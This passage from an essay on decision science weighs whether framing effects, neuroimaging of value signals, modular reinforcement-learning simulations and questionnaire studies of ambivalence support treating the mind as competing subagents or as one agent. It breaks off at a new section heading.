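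Listeners do draw accurate inferences of this kind, but Leong, McKenzie and Sher (2017), in *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, point out that these inferences might not cause the framing effect. One check is whether people who are better at drawing them show larger effects. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, tested this with sentences like "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which treats boys as the standard. After reading such sentences, many people said that the group named second was naturally better at maths. These people had found the implied meaning in 80% of the questions on a separate test, compared with 70% for people who chose the group named first. The difference is modest, but it remained after the researchers controlled for reflective thinking and for other social skills.

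Leakage explains the disease problem less well. Each version of the problem describes both programmes in the same terms, so a speaker who talks about people being saved isn't obviously recommending one over the other. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established that speakers choose between these wordings for reasons that would justify the listeners' choices.

### Half a description

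David Mandel proposed in 2014 that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved". If so, at least 200 people live under one certain programme and at least 400 die under the other, so it makes sense to prefer the first to the gamble and the gamble to the second. In one of Mandel's experiments, the framing effect disappeared when the wording was changed to "exactly 200". In another, which described 600 people at risk in a war zone, 64% of participants said they took the number to mean "at least", and only those participants showed the usual effect.

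The first of these results has not held up well. Data Colada, a blog that checks findings in behavioural science, repeated the experiment and still found a framing effect with the word "exactly". McKenzie and colleagues add that the "at least" reading is implausible for gambles over money, which also produce framing effects.

A related explanation is that the description of the certain programme is incomplete. "200 people will be saved" leaves out the 400 who won't be, while the description of the gamble includes both a good and a bad outcome. In 1995, Anton Kühberger found that the framing effect disappeared when he added the missing outcome.

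DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly (but Only Partly) From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, tested this with larger samples. They score a description +1 if it mentions only the good part of an outcome, −1 if it mentions only the bad part and 0 if it mentions both. The appeal of gambling depends on the gamble's score minus the certain option's:

- standard gain wording: 0 − 1 = −1, so people play safe
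- standard loss wording: 0 − (−1) = +1, so people gamble
- both options described in full: 0 − 0 = 0 in either wording, so there should be no effect

The model also predicts that the effect will reverse if the certain option is described as "400 people will not be saved" in the gain version and "200 people will not die" in the loss version. DeKay and Dou tried nine ways of describing the options in each version and found that they could enlarge or reverse the framing effect, much as the model predicts.

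This result is hard to explain with a simple subagent account in which talk of saving people activates a cautious part and talk of death activates a reckless one. "400 people will not be saved" is about saving people, but it makes gambling more attractive. A defender could say that parts respond to whether the news is good or bad, regardless of the words used. That explanation fits the result, but so does one with a single agent who thinks about whatever the sentence mentions.

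Missing information explains only part of the framing effect. When DeKay and Dou described both options in full, the effect was still about half its usual size. It was statistically significant in their samples of 906 and 1,697 people but not in a sample of 521 students. The "at least" reading can't explain the remaining effect either, because 200 saved and 400 not saved already account for all 600 people.

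### A different motive for each wording

Competing motives could explain the remaining effect. In 2006, Benedetto De Martino and colleagues looked for them by scanning the brains of 20 students and graduates. On each trial, participants received a sum of money, such as £50, and chose between keeping part of it for certain and gambling the whole sum. The certain option was worded as "keep £20" on some trials and "lose £30" on others, while a pie chart showed the same gamble in both cases. Participants gambled on 43% of trials with the "keep" wording and 62% with the "lose" wording.

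The amygdala, which is involved in emotion, was more active when people chose in line with the wording, by playing safe after "keep" or gambling after "lose". The anterior cingulate cortex was more active when they chose against the wording. De Martino and colleagues interpreted this as a sign of conflict between an emotional system and an analytic one, which is close to a subagent model with two parts.

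Activity in the orbital and medial prefrontal cortex was greater in people who resisted the framing effect, but amygdala activity did not predict which people the wording affected most. The study had only 20 participants, so this correlation is a weak basis for a theory of individual differences.

A later experiment scanned 143 people and compared their brain activity with patterns from more than 8,000 earlier imaging studies. Their activity looked most like that of a brain at rest when they chose in line with the wording, and most like that of a brain engaged in a task when they chose against it. The researchers concluded that the framing effect reflects how much people engage with the problem rather than a contest between emotion and control. On this interpretation, people who follow the wording make less effort, as a bounded-rationality model would predict. The next section covers the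 separate question of whether the brain has one signal of value or several.

The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez argues that a person can hold both framed preferences knowingly and rationally. His main example is Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter to a goddess or abandon his fleet. Agamemnon prefers following the goddess's will to failing his people, but prefers failing his people to murdering his daughter. He knows that following the goddess's will and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez calls such preferences quasi-cyclical and thinks they can be the right response to a situation with several sides.

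Critics reply that Agamemnon has ordinary preferences about different aspects of what he might do. In *Frames, trade-offs, and perspectives*, Weisel and Zultan (2022) say that Bermúdez confuses preferences over aspects with preferences over whole outcomes. *Ceteris paribus preferences, rational farming effects, and the extensionality principle* (2022) suggests that Agamemnon's preferences hold only if all else is equal. He would rather obey than fail his people if obeying did no other harm, but it does.

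The critics seem to be right about the logic, because someone can care about obedience and about his daughter without ranking the same act in two places. But they don't explain what he will do. Redescribing the sacrifice shouldn't change his mind if he has settled how much each aspect matters. If he hasn't, he is like the committee with vetoes, which can't rank its options, and a new description might tip him either way. McKenzie and colleagues make a similar point about framing in general, that when two options are unranked, a person who picks a different one under each wording hasn't necessarily made a mistake.

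Bermúdez doesn't apply his argument to the disease problem. He thinks people in the classic experiments usually fail to notice that the two versions are equivalent, and back away from their answers once they do.

### When the wording is arbitrary

The accounts make different predictions when people know the wording was chosen at random. If a coin toss decides whether the doctor quotes the survival rate or the death rate, both patients in the earlier calculation should put the chance of a better treatment back at 50%, so the leakage account predicts no framing effect. If the words activate a motive directly, the framing effect should be just as strong as before, because "15% die" is equally frightening when the wording is random.

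Ghasemi, Harris and Newell (2025), in *From preference shifts to information leaks*, ran a test close to this one in six preregistered experiments with 1,211 people. In some conditions, the speaker had less freedom to choose the wording. In others, the speaker competed with the listener, so the listener had less reason to trust any hint. Competition consistently weakened the framing effect, but limiting the speaker's freedom weakened it only sometimes, mostly when the same people saw both wordings.

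The competition result is good evidence that people treat wording as a message from someone. The other result fits the leakage account less well, because a speaker's wording can't reveal anything if the speaker didn't choose it. People may think harder about a rival's motives than about how much choice a speaker had. A subagent theorist could also say that a rival activates a suspicious part of the mind, but would need to have predicted this before seeing the data.

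De Martino and colleagues' experiment provides another test of the leakage explanation, though they didn't design it as one. The two wordings alternated unpredictably over many trials, so "keep £20" could hardly have been advice. All 20 people still showed the framing effect to some degree. Leakage can explain this only if people respond to wording out of habit, even when it carries no information. But the certain option mentioned only half the outcome, so this result can't distinguish competing motives from incomplete attention.

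Bermúdez cites an experiment with children that has the same difficulty. Walter Mischel and Nancy Baker told some children to think of marshmallows as white, puffy clouds, and others to think of them as yummy and chewy. To get a larger reward, the first group resisted eating a marshmallow for an average of 13 minutes, and the second group for 5. The children learned nothing new about marshmallows, so leakage is an unlikely explanation. But a child with a single set of goals would also find it easier to wait while thinking about clouds.

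### One person, both wordings

Most framing experiments show each person only one version, so they can't show whether anyone holds both preferences. Researchers who show people both versions usually try to disguise how similar they are. Aczel, Szollosi and Bago (2018), in *The Effect of Transparency on Framing Effects in Within‐Subject Designs*, attribute this practice to a long-standing assumption that people who realize what the experiment is testing will override their first answer to be consistent.

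In 1984, Kahneman and Tversky described something more like inner conflict. They wrote that people who had given conflicting answers to the disease problem remained puzzled even after rereading it. These people still wanted to play safe in one version and gamble in the other, but they also wanted to be consistent. This description fits subagent models very well, but as McKenzie and colleagues point out, Kahneman and Tversky didn't report how many people reacted this way.

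In 1993, Deborah Frisch studied people whose answers to the disease problem changed with the wording. Afterwards, 69% of them in one experiment and 47% in another said that the two versions should be treated the same. The rest saw no error in their answers.

McKenzie and colleagues gave people both versions in turn and analysed the answers of the 53% who passed a difficult comprehension question. Of these, 71% chose the certain programme in the gain version and 55% in the loss version. So at least 16% switched from the certain programme to the gamble when the wording changed from gains to losses. Random errors would have produced about as many switches in the other direction. Still, only about 20% of people showed a framing effect in total. Most gave the same answer twice, either because the wording didn't affect them or because they remembered their first answer.

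The participants then saw the two versions side by side and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. Those who had answered differently gave an average rating of 1.3, and the others 0.1. McKenzie and colleagues then presented one argument for consistency and another that one can reasonably see such a problem from several perspectives. Neither group's ratings changed much. People also rarely changed their ratings of ground beef. 45% rated it differently under the labels "85% lean" and "15% fat", but only 15% of all participants changed a rating when they saw the labels together.

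These answers, like some of the axiom violations that people refused to correct, are evidence against the view that framing effects are always slips that people regret. They also show little conflict. We might expect someone whose parts were pulling in opposite directions to feel torn on seeing both versions, but people who had switched mostly thought that switching was fine. In De Martino and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 20 participants seemed unaware that the wording had affected them. Someone who hasn't ranked the options and goes by the wording could give the same answers without discomfort.

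A better test would let people put off the decision, because asking how reasonable an answer is doesn't measure how torn someone feels. An experimenter could describe both programmes in full, toss a coin in front of the participants to choose the wording, and let them defer for a small penalty. Some participants would see one wording and others both. A single agent who had been thinking about only half of the outcome should find the choice easier when shown both wordings, and so defer less. If instead each wording activates a part of the mind with its own preference, and either part can block a decision, people who see both should defer more.

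## Brain imaging: one valuation signal or several?

In Fudenberg and Levine's dual-self model, choices can't show whether the student who went to the film has two selves or one, but brain imaging might. If one set of brain regions favours the film tonight and another favours the concert next week, "selves" refers to something physical. If the brain instead gives each outing a single value and compares the values, "selves" may only be a way of describing a discount function.

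Most studies of this question use functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures blood oxygen as an indirect sign of how active a region's neurons are.

### Two ways to produce the same choice

The student who chose the film had a present bias, β, of 0.55 and a discount factor, δ, of 0.99 a week. Two systems could produce exactly the same choices if the brain added their outputs together. An impulsive system counts only pleasures available now and has a weight of 0.45. A patient system counts every pleasure, takes off 1% for each week of delay and has a weight of 0.55. For outings worth 10 and 15 points, this gives:

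| | Film tonight | Concert next week | Film in week 25 | Concert in week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulsive system | 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient system | 5.5 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
| Total | 10 | 8.2 | 4.3 | 6.4 |

The totals are the values that the quasi-hyperbolic formula gave for a single self. If the brain values every kind of option on one scale, a "common currency", then activity in some region should track the totals, and the same region should track the value of snacks and friendships. If two systems compete, one region should track the top row and not respond to next week's concert, another should track the middle row, and their relative activity should predict what the student does.

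### Money today

In 2004, Samuel McClure, David Laibson, George Loewenstein and Jonathan Cohen scanned 14 people as they chose between a smaller sum of money and a larger one paid at least two weeks later. The sums ranged from $5 to $40. The smaller sum was available that day, in two weeks or in a month, and each person received one of their choices, picked at random.

Several regions were more active when people could get money that day. They included the ventral striatum, deep in the brain, and the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the middle of the forehead. Both receive many connections from neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward. McClure's team identified these regions with β. To find regions that might correspond to δ, the team looked for regions that were active during every choice, whatever the delay. It then kept only those that were more active when the choice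 was difficult, which excluded regions such as the visual cortex. This left areas towards the sides of the prefrontal cortex and in the parietal cortex, which other research has linked to planning and calculation.

When people could have had money that day but chose to wait, the δ regions were more active than the β regions. When they took the money that day, the two sets of regions were about equally active. The team concluded that two separate systems value immediate and delayed rewards.

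But a single system would also respond more strongly to money today, because an impatient person values it more. In the table, the two outings total 18 when one is tonight and 11 when both are half a year away. To account for this, McClure's team repeated the analysis with a correction for value. But they assumed that value falls by a constant 7.5% a week, so the correction couldn't remove the extra drop in value between today and later that hyperbolic and quasi-hyperbolic discounters show.

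### The same regions at every delay

Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher tested the two explanations in 2007 by measuring each person's discounting before scanning them. Ten people each made several hundred choices between $20 immediately and a larger sum after a delay of six hours to six months (Glimcher, Kable and Louie, 2007, *Neuroeconomic Studies of Impulsivity*). For each person, the researchers worked out how much money at each delay was worth the same as $20 now.

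Suppose a woman is indifferent between $20 now and $40 in a month. A brain region that tracks the overall value she places on each option should respond equally to both. A region that discounts delayed rewards more steeply than she does should respond less to the $40 than to the $20, and one that discounts them less steeply should respond more to the $40.

McClure's team had identified the medial prefrontal cortex, the ventral striatum and the posterior cingulate cortex with β, but all three also responded to delayed money. Their activity followed each person's own discount curve, even though the most impulsive participant's discount rate was more than ten times that of the most patient. None of the three regions seemed to discount faster or slower than the person did.

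This result removes the main evidence for an impulsive system, because the three regions should not have responded to delayed money if they formed one. It is weaker evidence against a patient system, which could lie outside those regions. The experiment also had only ten participants, so it could have missed small differences between the regions.

A second experiment added 60 days to every date. Neither system in the table gives special treatment to money in 60 days over money in 90, so people should have become more patient, but their discount curves were as steep as before. In *An "as soon as possible" effect in human intertemporal decision making*, Kable and Glimcher (2010) propose that value falls hyperbolically from the soonest reward on offer. They also propose that a few valuation areas are a "final common pathway" to choice.

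People who choose like this would not reverse their decisions as the student did over the film, because delaying both options equally doesn't change which one they prefer. Scanning their brains therefore can't show what causes such reversals. They may have chosen this way because the rewards were money. Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger's participants also showed little present bias about money, but they postponed tedious work.

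### Juice now, or in ten minutes

Juice is a better reward than money for this purpose because people can't bank it. McClure, Ericson and colleagues (2007), in *Time discounting for primary rewards*, gave thirsty people choices such as 2 ml of a drink now or 3 ml in five minutes. The reward regions were again more active when a drink was available immediately, and the relative activity of the two groups of regions predicted choice. When the researchers delayed every drink by at least ten minutes, the reward regions were no longer more active for choices that included the earliest drink.

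An impulsive system that ignores anything delayed would produce this result, but a single hyperbolic signal might too. If a drink's value is 1/(1 + 0.1D) after a delay of D minutes, delaying an immediate drink by five minutes lowers its value by a third. Extending the delay from ten minutes to fifteen lowers it by only a tenth of the original value, and a scanner could easily miss a difference that small.

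*Delay discounting without decision-making* provides further evidence for a special response to immediacy. Activity in the reward regions did not differ between rewards in 10 days and rewards in 100. If her discounting is hyperbolic, the woman who is indifferent between $20 now and $40 in a month should value a reward in 10 days more than three times as much as the same reward in 100 days, so a single valuation signal should have shown the difference. But the participants were classifying rewards, not choosing between them, and the paper acknowledges that they may have ignored the exact delay.

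The larger body of evidence favours a single system. According to *Charting the brain networks of impulsivity*, which combines many experiments, the regions active when people choose the sooner reward largely overlap with the regions that track subjective value. Choosing the later reward did not consistently activate any region. This is hard to reconcile with the two-system account, which attributes those choices to a patient system.

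Still, comparing money now with money later may not be the best way to separate the systems, because both are money. *Arbitration between controlled and impulsive choices* reports that different regions represented the immediate and long-term value of an action, and that the balance between them shifted with the choice people made. This resembles the top two rows of the table more than any result about delayed money does. But it doesn't show that either region has a goal of its own, because a single person could weigh immediate and long-term value as two features of the same action.

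### Food, faces and money

The evidence for a common currency extends beyond studies of delay. In 2012, Dino Levy and Glimcher combined 13 imaging studies and found that activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the front of the brain, tracked the value of several kinds of reward. In 2013, Oscar Bartra and colleagues combined 206 studies and found that activity there and in the ventral striatum rose with the subjective value of money and of other rewards such as food.

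Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, requires a common currency to show how much better one option is than another on a scale that all options share, not just which option is preferred. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* questions the idea of a common currency but describes an experiment that comes close to meeting this standard. In that experiment, part of the region tracked the rate at which people would exchange money for a look at an attractive face. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, trained a program to read the value of lotteries from brain activity recorded when people saw the lotteries. The program could then read the value of lotteries that people heard.

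However, overlapping activity does not prove a common scale. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* points out that better rewards are also more exciting, so activity that seems to track value may track excitement. Punishments help separate the two, because losing $50 is exciting but bad. In Bartra and colleagues' analysis, the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex responded to both very good and very bad outcomes, as one would expect if they track importance.

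Brain activity that tracks value does not necessarily cause choices, either. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites electrical stimulation experiments that linked values in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, to choice. But in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switching off the middle part of that region left rats' choices unchanged. The brain may have several copies of the value signal, in which case a common scale would not have to depend on a single brain region.

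### Dieters who weigh health

In 2009, Todd Hare, Colin Camerer and Antonio Rangel found that self-control, which looks like the clearest case of one part of the mind restraining another, has a simpler explanation. They scanned dieters who had rated foods for taste and health and were choosing what to eat. In both successful and unsuccessful dieters, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) followed the value they gave each food. *Activity in dlPFC and its effective connectivity to vmPFC*, a later paper on the same mechanism, explains that the two groups differed in how much weight they gave to health and taste.

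Suppose crisps score 5 for taste and 1 for health, and an apple scores 3 and 5. A dieter who averages the two scores values the crisps at 3 and the apple at 4, and eats the apple. A dieter who counts only taste values the crisps at 5 and the apple at 3, and eats the crisps. In both cases a single signal determines the choice, which doesn't require a health-conscious subagent to override a greedy one at the last moment.

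Hare and colleagues also found that the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the upper side of the front of the brain, was more active when people resisted tasty but unhealthy food. They suggested that this region changes the weights given to taste and health. *Can we have a second helping?*, a preregistered replication, again found the value signal but found no strong support for this role. So the evidence that successful dieters weigh health is stronger than the evidence about how they come to do so.

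A subagent theorist can accept all of this, because it is the weighted-sum rule with changing weights, as in Sotala's model. But if taste and health are only features of food, as price is a feature of a beer, calling them parts of the mind adds little.

### Does the brain compute value at all?

Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute values for options. Their argument, as Sripada summarises it, draws partly on learning methods called policy gradients. These give each action a probability, raising it when the action turns out well and lowering it when it turns out badly. In rock, paper, scissors, the learner ends up playing each move a third of the time. That 1/3 is the probability of playing rock and doesn't measure how much rock is worth.

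The imaging evidence is hard to interpret because people usually choose what they value, so brain activity that correlates with an option's value might only reflect their tendency to choose it. Hayden and Niv add that people often use shortcuts instead of calculating values, and that the brain's systems for choosing actions may not use a common scale.

Sripada replies that even this learner needs a common currency, because it adds up all its rewards to decide how far to change each probability. It uses the sum while learning, and the sum need not exist when it chooses. This reply seems right about the method, but it makes the common-currency view harder to test, because the view could be true even if scans of people choosing found no value signal. Sripada does say that strong evidence that people make a given type of decision by fixed rules or by rank alone would refute the view for that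 type. De Clippel and Eliaz's bargaining selves choose by rank alone, so evidence for them would also be evidence against a common currency.

The dispute is not really about subagents, though. Hayden and Niv's learner has no values to compare, but it is still one learner.

### One learner or four

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023) uses computer simulations to suggest why a brain might have parts, even though a single scale for value would be convenient. It compares a learner that has a separate module for each bodily need with one that tries to satisfy all its needs using a single measure of success.

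*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes the method in detail. A simulated creature moves around a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. It has four internal supplies, comparable to water or blood sugar, which run down steadily and each have a target level of 5. The single learner receives a reward whenever its overall need falls. In the divided learner, each of four modules receives a reward only when its own supply gets closer to 5. At every step, each module scores the four possible moves, the program adds up the scores for each move, and the creature almost always makes the move with the highest total. Both learners had about 1.09 million adjustable settings, so the divided one had no advantage in size.

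The single learner needed a long period of random moves to discover where everything was, while the divided learner did at least as well with almost no random moves. When the water module controls movement, for example, the creature goes to places where the food module would never have sent it, and the food module learns about them too.

Dulberg and colleagues also fixed one supply at 20 halfway through. The divided learner kept the other three near 5, while the single learner's control of them deteriorated without clearly recovering. Some of this may be due to the formula for overall need, which is the square root of the sum of the fourth powers of the four errors. If one supply is off by 1 and the others are correct, putting it right earns the single learner a reward of 1. If another supply is stuck 15 above its target, the same correction earns only

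√(15⁴ + 1) − √(15⁴) ≈ 0.002

The modules don't have this problem, because each one's reward depends only on its own supply. A single learner whose overall need was the plain sum of the four errors wouldn't have it either. This test therefore exaggerates the advantage of having parts, though the advantage in exploration doesn't depend on a stuck supply. The 2023 paper also reports that the divided learner handles a growing number of needs better than the single learner does.

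The simulations suggest why evolution might have favoured separate modules, but they are not evidence that it did, because the researchers built the modules in and did not compare the creature's behaviour with that of real people. The paper says only that the same principles "may also explain" why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves. The simulations also do not predict which inconsistencies people should show, or that a module should ever accept a loss to restrict another.

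### Looking upstream

The divided learner also shows why a single final signal doesn't rule out parts. Suppose the food module gives 6 points to moving north and 1 to moving east, while the water module gives 1 to north and 4 to east. The totals are 7 and 5, so the creature moves north. A researcher who scanned only the last stage would see just the totals and might conclude that the creature has one goal. Any body that can move in only one direction at a time must combine its parts' suggestions somewhere. The evidence for a final common pathway therefore counts against models in which selves compete for control until the moment of action, but not against models in which parts contribute earlier.

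There is some evidence that value signals are more varied earlier in processing. Shuster and Levy found that the visual and auditory cortices also respond to value, each for its own sense. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites recent findings that individual dopamine neurons signal errors about different features of a reward, and that several separate pathways from the body feed into the dopamine system. The paper grants that having many drives is not enough to refute a single scale, since a fixed formula can combine them. It argues that bodily needs are hard to combine this way because they are constraints to satisfy, not quantities to maximise. But Sripada's common currency allows for needs with a target, and Dulberg and colleagues' single learner has four such needs. The argument works only if some needs can't be traded off against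 others, for example if no amount of food makes up for having no water.

Separate value signals don't by themselves show that the mind has separate parts, just as the amygdala's response to wording didn't show that people have an emotional self. Evidence that the parts learn separately, as the modules do, would be better. Suppose a hungry and thirsty person expects a drink but gets a snack that is worth exactly as much to them. A single learner with one measure of success would have no error to correct, because the total reward matches what it predicted. In a divided learner, both modules would have an error to correct, because the water module received less than it predicted and the food module received more.

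An experimenter could look for two signals that move in opposite directions after such a swap, a pattern that surprise alone should not produce. The experimenter could then test whether these signals help predict the person's next choice between food and drink, beyond what the overall value of each option already predicts. If sensitive recordings showed only overall value at every stage, even in people who said they were torn, that would be evidence against physically separate subagents in the brain. An ordinary scanner could not rule out such signals on its own, because each point in its image averages the activity of many neurons, and two intermingled groups with opposite responses could cancel out.

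## Ambivalence measured by questionnaire as a predictor of changing attitudes

Asking people whether they are torn is cheaper than scanning their brains. Social psychologists have long used questionnaires to measure ambivalence, meaning mixed reactions to one thing, and some have followed people to see whether the ambivalent ones change their minds. To be testable, a subagent model needs a measure like this, which doesn't depend on the choices the model is supposed to explain. If parts of a person disagree about exercise, the person should report mixed reactions beforehand and then waver more than people who don't report them.

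### Liking and disliking the same thing

A single scale from bad to good can't detect ambivalence, because someone with strong reactions both ways and someone who doesn't care may both tick the middle. *Beyond the bipolar* (2025), a paper on measuring satisfaction, argues for two separate scales in such cases. Psychologists who study ambivalence ask people how positive their reactions are, ignoring anything negative, and then the reverse. Potential ambivalence is high when both reactions are strong and about equal. The usual measure is the Griffin formula, where P is the positive rating and N the negative one:

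ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

| Positive | Negative | Ambivalence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 |

The score is positive when the stronger reaction is less than three times the weaker. Like the Griffin formula, Flanigan and Si's model of indecision uses total support and the lead of one side. The job offer abroad and the bottled water had the same lead in that model, but their Griffin scores are 0.375 and −0.025.

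Felt ambivalence is the conflict people say they experience. Questionnaires measure it directly, by asking how conflicted, mixed or undecided someone feels.

### Mixed but not torn

The two measures are only weakly related. Ng (2022) cites correlations of 0.36 to 0.52 from an earlier study whose formulas were designed to predict felt ambivalence, but found only 0.09 among 136 students in Singapore who answered questions about flu vaccination. *The experience of recurring ambivalence and its relation to effortful problem-focused coping* (Pauer, Rutjens and van Harreveld, 2026) found 0.21 among 496 people in Britain. The study asked everyone to name a topic they felt ambivalent about, which probably lowered the correlation by leaving out people with one-sided views.

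People can have mixed reactions without thinking of both sides at once. Pauer and colleagues describe research that followed people through daily life and found that their mixed reactions lay dormant until they had to make a difficult decision. A message can also bring both sides to mind. In Ng's study, students with more mixed reactions felt more conflicted after reading a factual message in favour of vaccination, but not after an emotional one.

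People may also feel torn for reasons other than mixed reactions. They may expect to hear good objections, wish they held a different view, or disagree with someone they respect.

A subagent theorist could accept either a strong or a weak correlation, since Sotala's account allows for parts that people don't notice. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say beforehand which measure should predict behaviour.

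### Do mixed attitudes change more?

The early evidence was inconsistent. In 2000, Christopher Armitage and Mark Conner reported that ambivalence did not predict how stable 346 people's attitudes were, but in their experiment with 344 people, a persuasive message had more effect on ambivalent attitudes. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability* (Luttrell, Petty and Briñol, 2020) lists two other studies that found no link between ambivalence and stability and two that found a link.

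Luttrell, Petty and Briñol had proposed in 2016 that the effect depends on people's certainty about their attitudes. In three studies of students' attitudes to organic food, alcohol and the politician Mitt Romney, the more certain students changed their attitudes less when those attitudes were one-sided, but more when they were mixed.

They then looked for the same pattern in a 1999 survey that asked Florida voters about abortion twice, roughly four months apart. Of the 418 voters with usable answers both times, 104 changed their answer, including 41 who switched between "pro-choice" and "pro-life". The main analysis covered 368 voters, who had also rated how much they agreed that they had mixed feelings and beliefs about abortion, and that their views were "absolutely correct".

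Among the most certain voters, each extra point of agreement with the "mixed" statement, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds of a changed answer by about 1.5 (95% interval 1.2 to 1.9). Among voters with low certainty, the multiplier was only 1.07 (0.85 to 1.35). This difference was statistically significant. The more surprising result from 2016, that certainty makes mixed attitudes less stable, appeared only as a trend that could easily be due to chance. Voters who felt torn were also more likely to change their answers, but this effect did not depend on certainty.

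Parts that take turns could produce this pattern if each is sure of its own view while in charge. Luttrell and colleagues explain it with a single agent that has limited recall. On their account, someone with mixed reactions remembers different considerations on different days and, if confident, trusts whichever ones come to mind. A noise model fits less well, because under it certainty should reduce errors whether or not an attitude is mixed, but only the student studies clearly contradict it.

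Two interviews also aren't enough to distinguish someone who keeps wavering from someone who has made up their mind. Pauer and colleagues found that people who felt more ambivalent were slightly keener to resolve their ambivalence (a correlation of 0.19), so some changes of attitude may end a conflict. A third interview would help, because if two parts were in charge equally often and at random, about half the voters who had switched sides by the second interview would switch back by the third, while those who had settled the question would not.

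### A weaker guide to behaviour

Ambivalence predicts a gap between attitudes and behaviour more consistently than it predicts attitude change. In *Moderating role of attitudinal ambivalence within the theory of planned behaviour*, Conner, Povey and colleagues asked 232 British adults about 20 healthy eating habits. Attitudes predicted behaviour less well among more ambivalent participants.

The effect can be small. In *Felt Ambivalence Weakens the Attitude–Intention Pathway for Regular Leisure-Time Physical Activity*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,714 adolescents in Shanghai three times, two weeks apart. Each extra point of favourable attitude towards exercise was associated with 0.67 points more intention to exercise among those who felt little ambivalence about it, and 0.49 points more among those who felt a lot. Ambivalence had no significant direct effect on how much exercise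 the adolescents later reported.

Other research has tested whether the conflicting reactions need to point in opposite directions. It compared what people thought of a behaviour, such as whether it was beneficial, with how much they enjoyed it. The four samples, which covered two eating habits, smoking and exercise, ranged from 135 to 4,933 people. In all four, attitudes predicted behaviour less well when thoughts and feelings were further apart. Once the researchers allowed for the size of this gap, it made no detectable difference whether thoughts and feelings pointed in opposite directions.

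This is hard to explain with a model that has a thinking part and a feeling part. If one part considers exercise excellent and the other finds it mildly pleasant, both favor going running, so neither should hold the person back. A simpler explanation is that two disagreeing ratings measure a single attitude poorly. Among the 909 people asked about exercise, the effect was also no longer significant after the researchers controlled for how much people already exercised.

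Unstable attitudes may partly explain the gap. Conner (2021) found in *Attitude stability as a moderator* that attitudes predict behaviour better when they are stable, though the effect was smaller in studies that questioned people three or four times than in those that questioned them twice.

*Attitude-Based Self-Regulation* (Buttlar, 2024) uses a diary study to apply the idea of ambivalence to self-control. People who distracted themselves or suppressed their thoughts reported more conflict afterwards. This might be because a silenced part was resisting, but people may also use these strategies mainly when they face a hard struggle.

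### Near ties, ignorance and careless answers

The Griffin formula itself makes some of these results hard to interpret. Ullrich, Schermelleh-Engel and Böttcher (2008), in *The Moderator Effect That Wasn't There*, warn that a single score mixes up the effect of ambivalence with the effects of the positive and negative ratings it comes from. Take people whose positive rating is 4 and whose negative rating is no higher. Their ambivalence is

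(4 + N)/2 − (4 − N) = 1.5N − 2

so it is just the negative rating on a different scale. If the more ambivalent people in this group exercise less, they may simply dislike exercise more.

High scores also tend to come from people whose reactions nearly balance, and a noise model therefore predicts that they will change their answers often. A fairer test would compare people with ratings of 3 and 3 to people with ratings of 1 and 1. Both groups are exactly balanced, so they would change their answers equally often if random error of the same size were the only cause.

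Indifference is a less likely explanation. Pauer and colleagues asked 838 people to name a topic they were either ambivalent or indifferent about. On a seven-point scale of conflict, the ambivalent groups averaged 4.9 and 4.5, and the indifferent groups 2.8 and 2.1. The Florida voters whose answers depended most on their ambivalence also thought their views were absolutely correct, which suggests they weren't indifferent. Their certainty is weaker evidence against ignorance, since people can be certain about things they know little about.

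Careless answering is harder to rule out. A voter who agrees with every statement will report both mixed feelings and certainty, and if he also answers the abortion question at random, he will often seem to change his mind. A few such voters could produce much of the pattern. In the 2016 studies, the result held after a correction for measurement error, but Luttrell and colleagues couldn't apply that correction to the Florida survey because it had only one question about people's position.

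### Is inconsistency a trait?

If ambivalent people are less coherent in general, some people must be reliably less coherent than others. Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues tested this in *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (2022), using eight datasets covering more than 1,600 people. In their own experiments, participants divided imaginary money between themselves and their best friend at varying exchange rates. The researchers scored each person on how closely the choices fitted a single ranking. One score measures how much money the inconsistencies waste, and another measures the size of the largest set of choices that are consistent with each other.

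Reliability here means the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between people. The researchers counted reliability below 0.5 as poor and 0.75 or more as good. When 97 people repeated the task after five months, the reliability of the two scores was 0.51 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.65) and 0.53 (0.36 to 0.66). In five published datasets, the reliability of the money score ranged from 0.18 to 0.50.

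The main reason seems to be that people differ little from one another, not that the scores are very noisy. Most participants were highly consistent. Assuming that someone would score the average was about twice as accurate a way to predict their next score as using their previous one. Nitsch and colleagues also let people revise some of their choices, but this did not make them more consistent. Unlike the students who corrected their violations of transitivity, these participants saw only their earlier choices, with no explanation of any inconsistency.

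So inconsistency is at best a weak trait, and this makes links with ambivalence hard to detect. Suppose the true correlation between felt ambivalence and inconsistency is 0.30. If the reliability of the inconsistency score is 0.51 and that of the ambivalence questionnaire is 0.66, as it was in Pauer and colleagues' first study, researchers should expect to observe

0.30 × √(0.51 × 0.66) ≈ 0.17

To have an 80% chance of detecting this, they would need about 260 people instead of 85.

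Subagent models, however, predict that the same person will be inconsistent in choices where her parts disagree and consistent in the rest, so they don't require inconsistency to be a trait. Researchers should therefore compare different choices by one person rather than compare different people.

### Predicting which choices will waver

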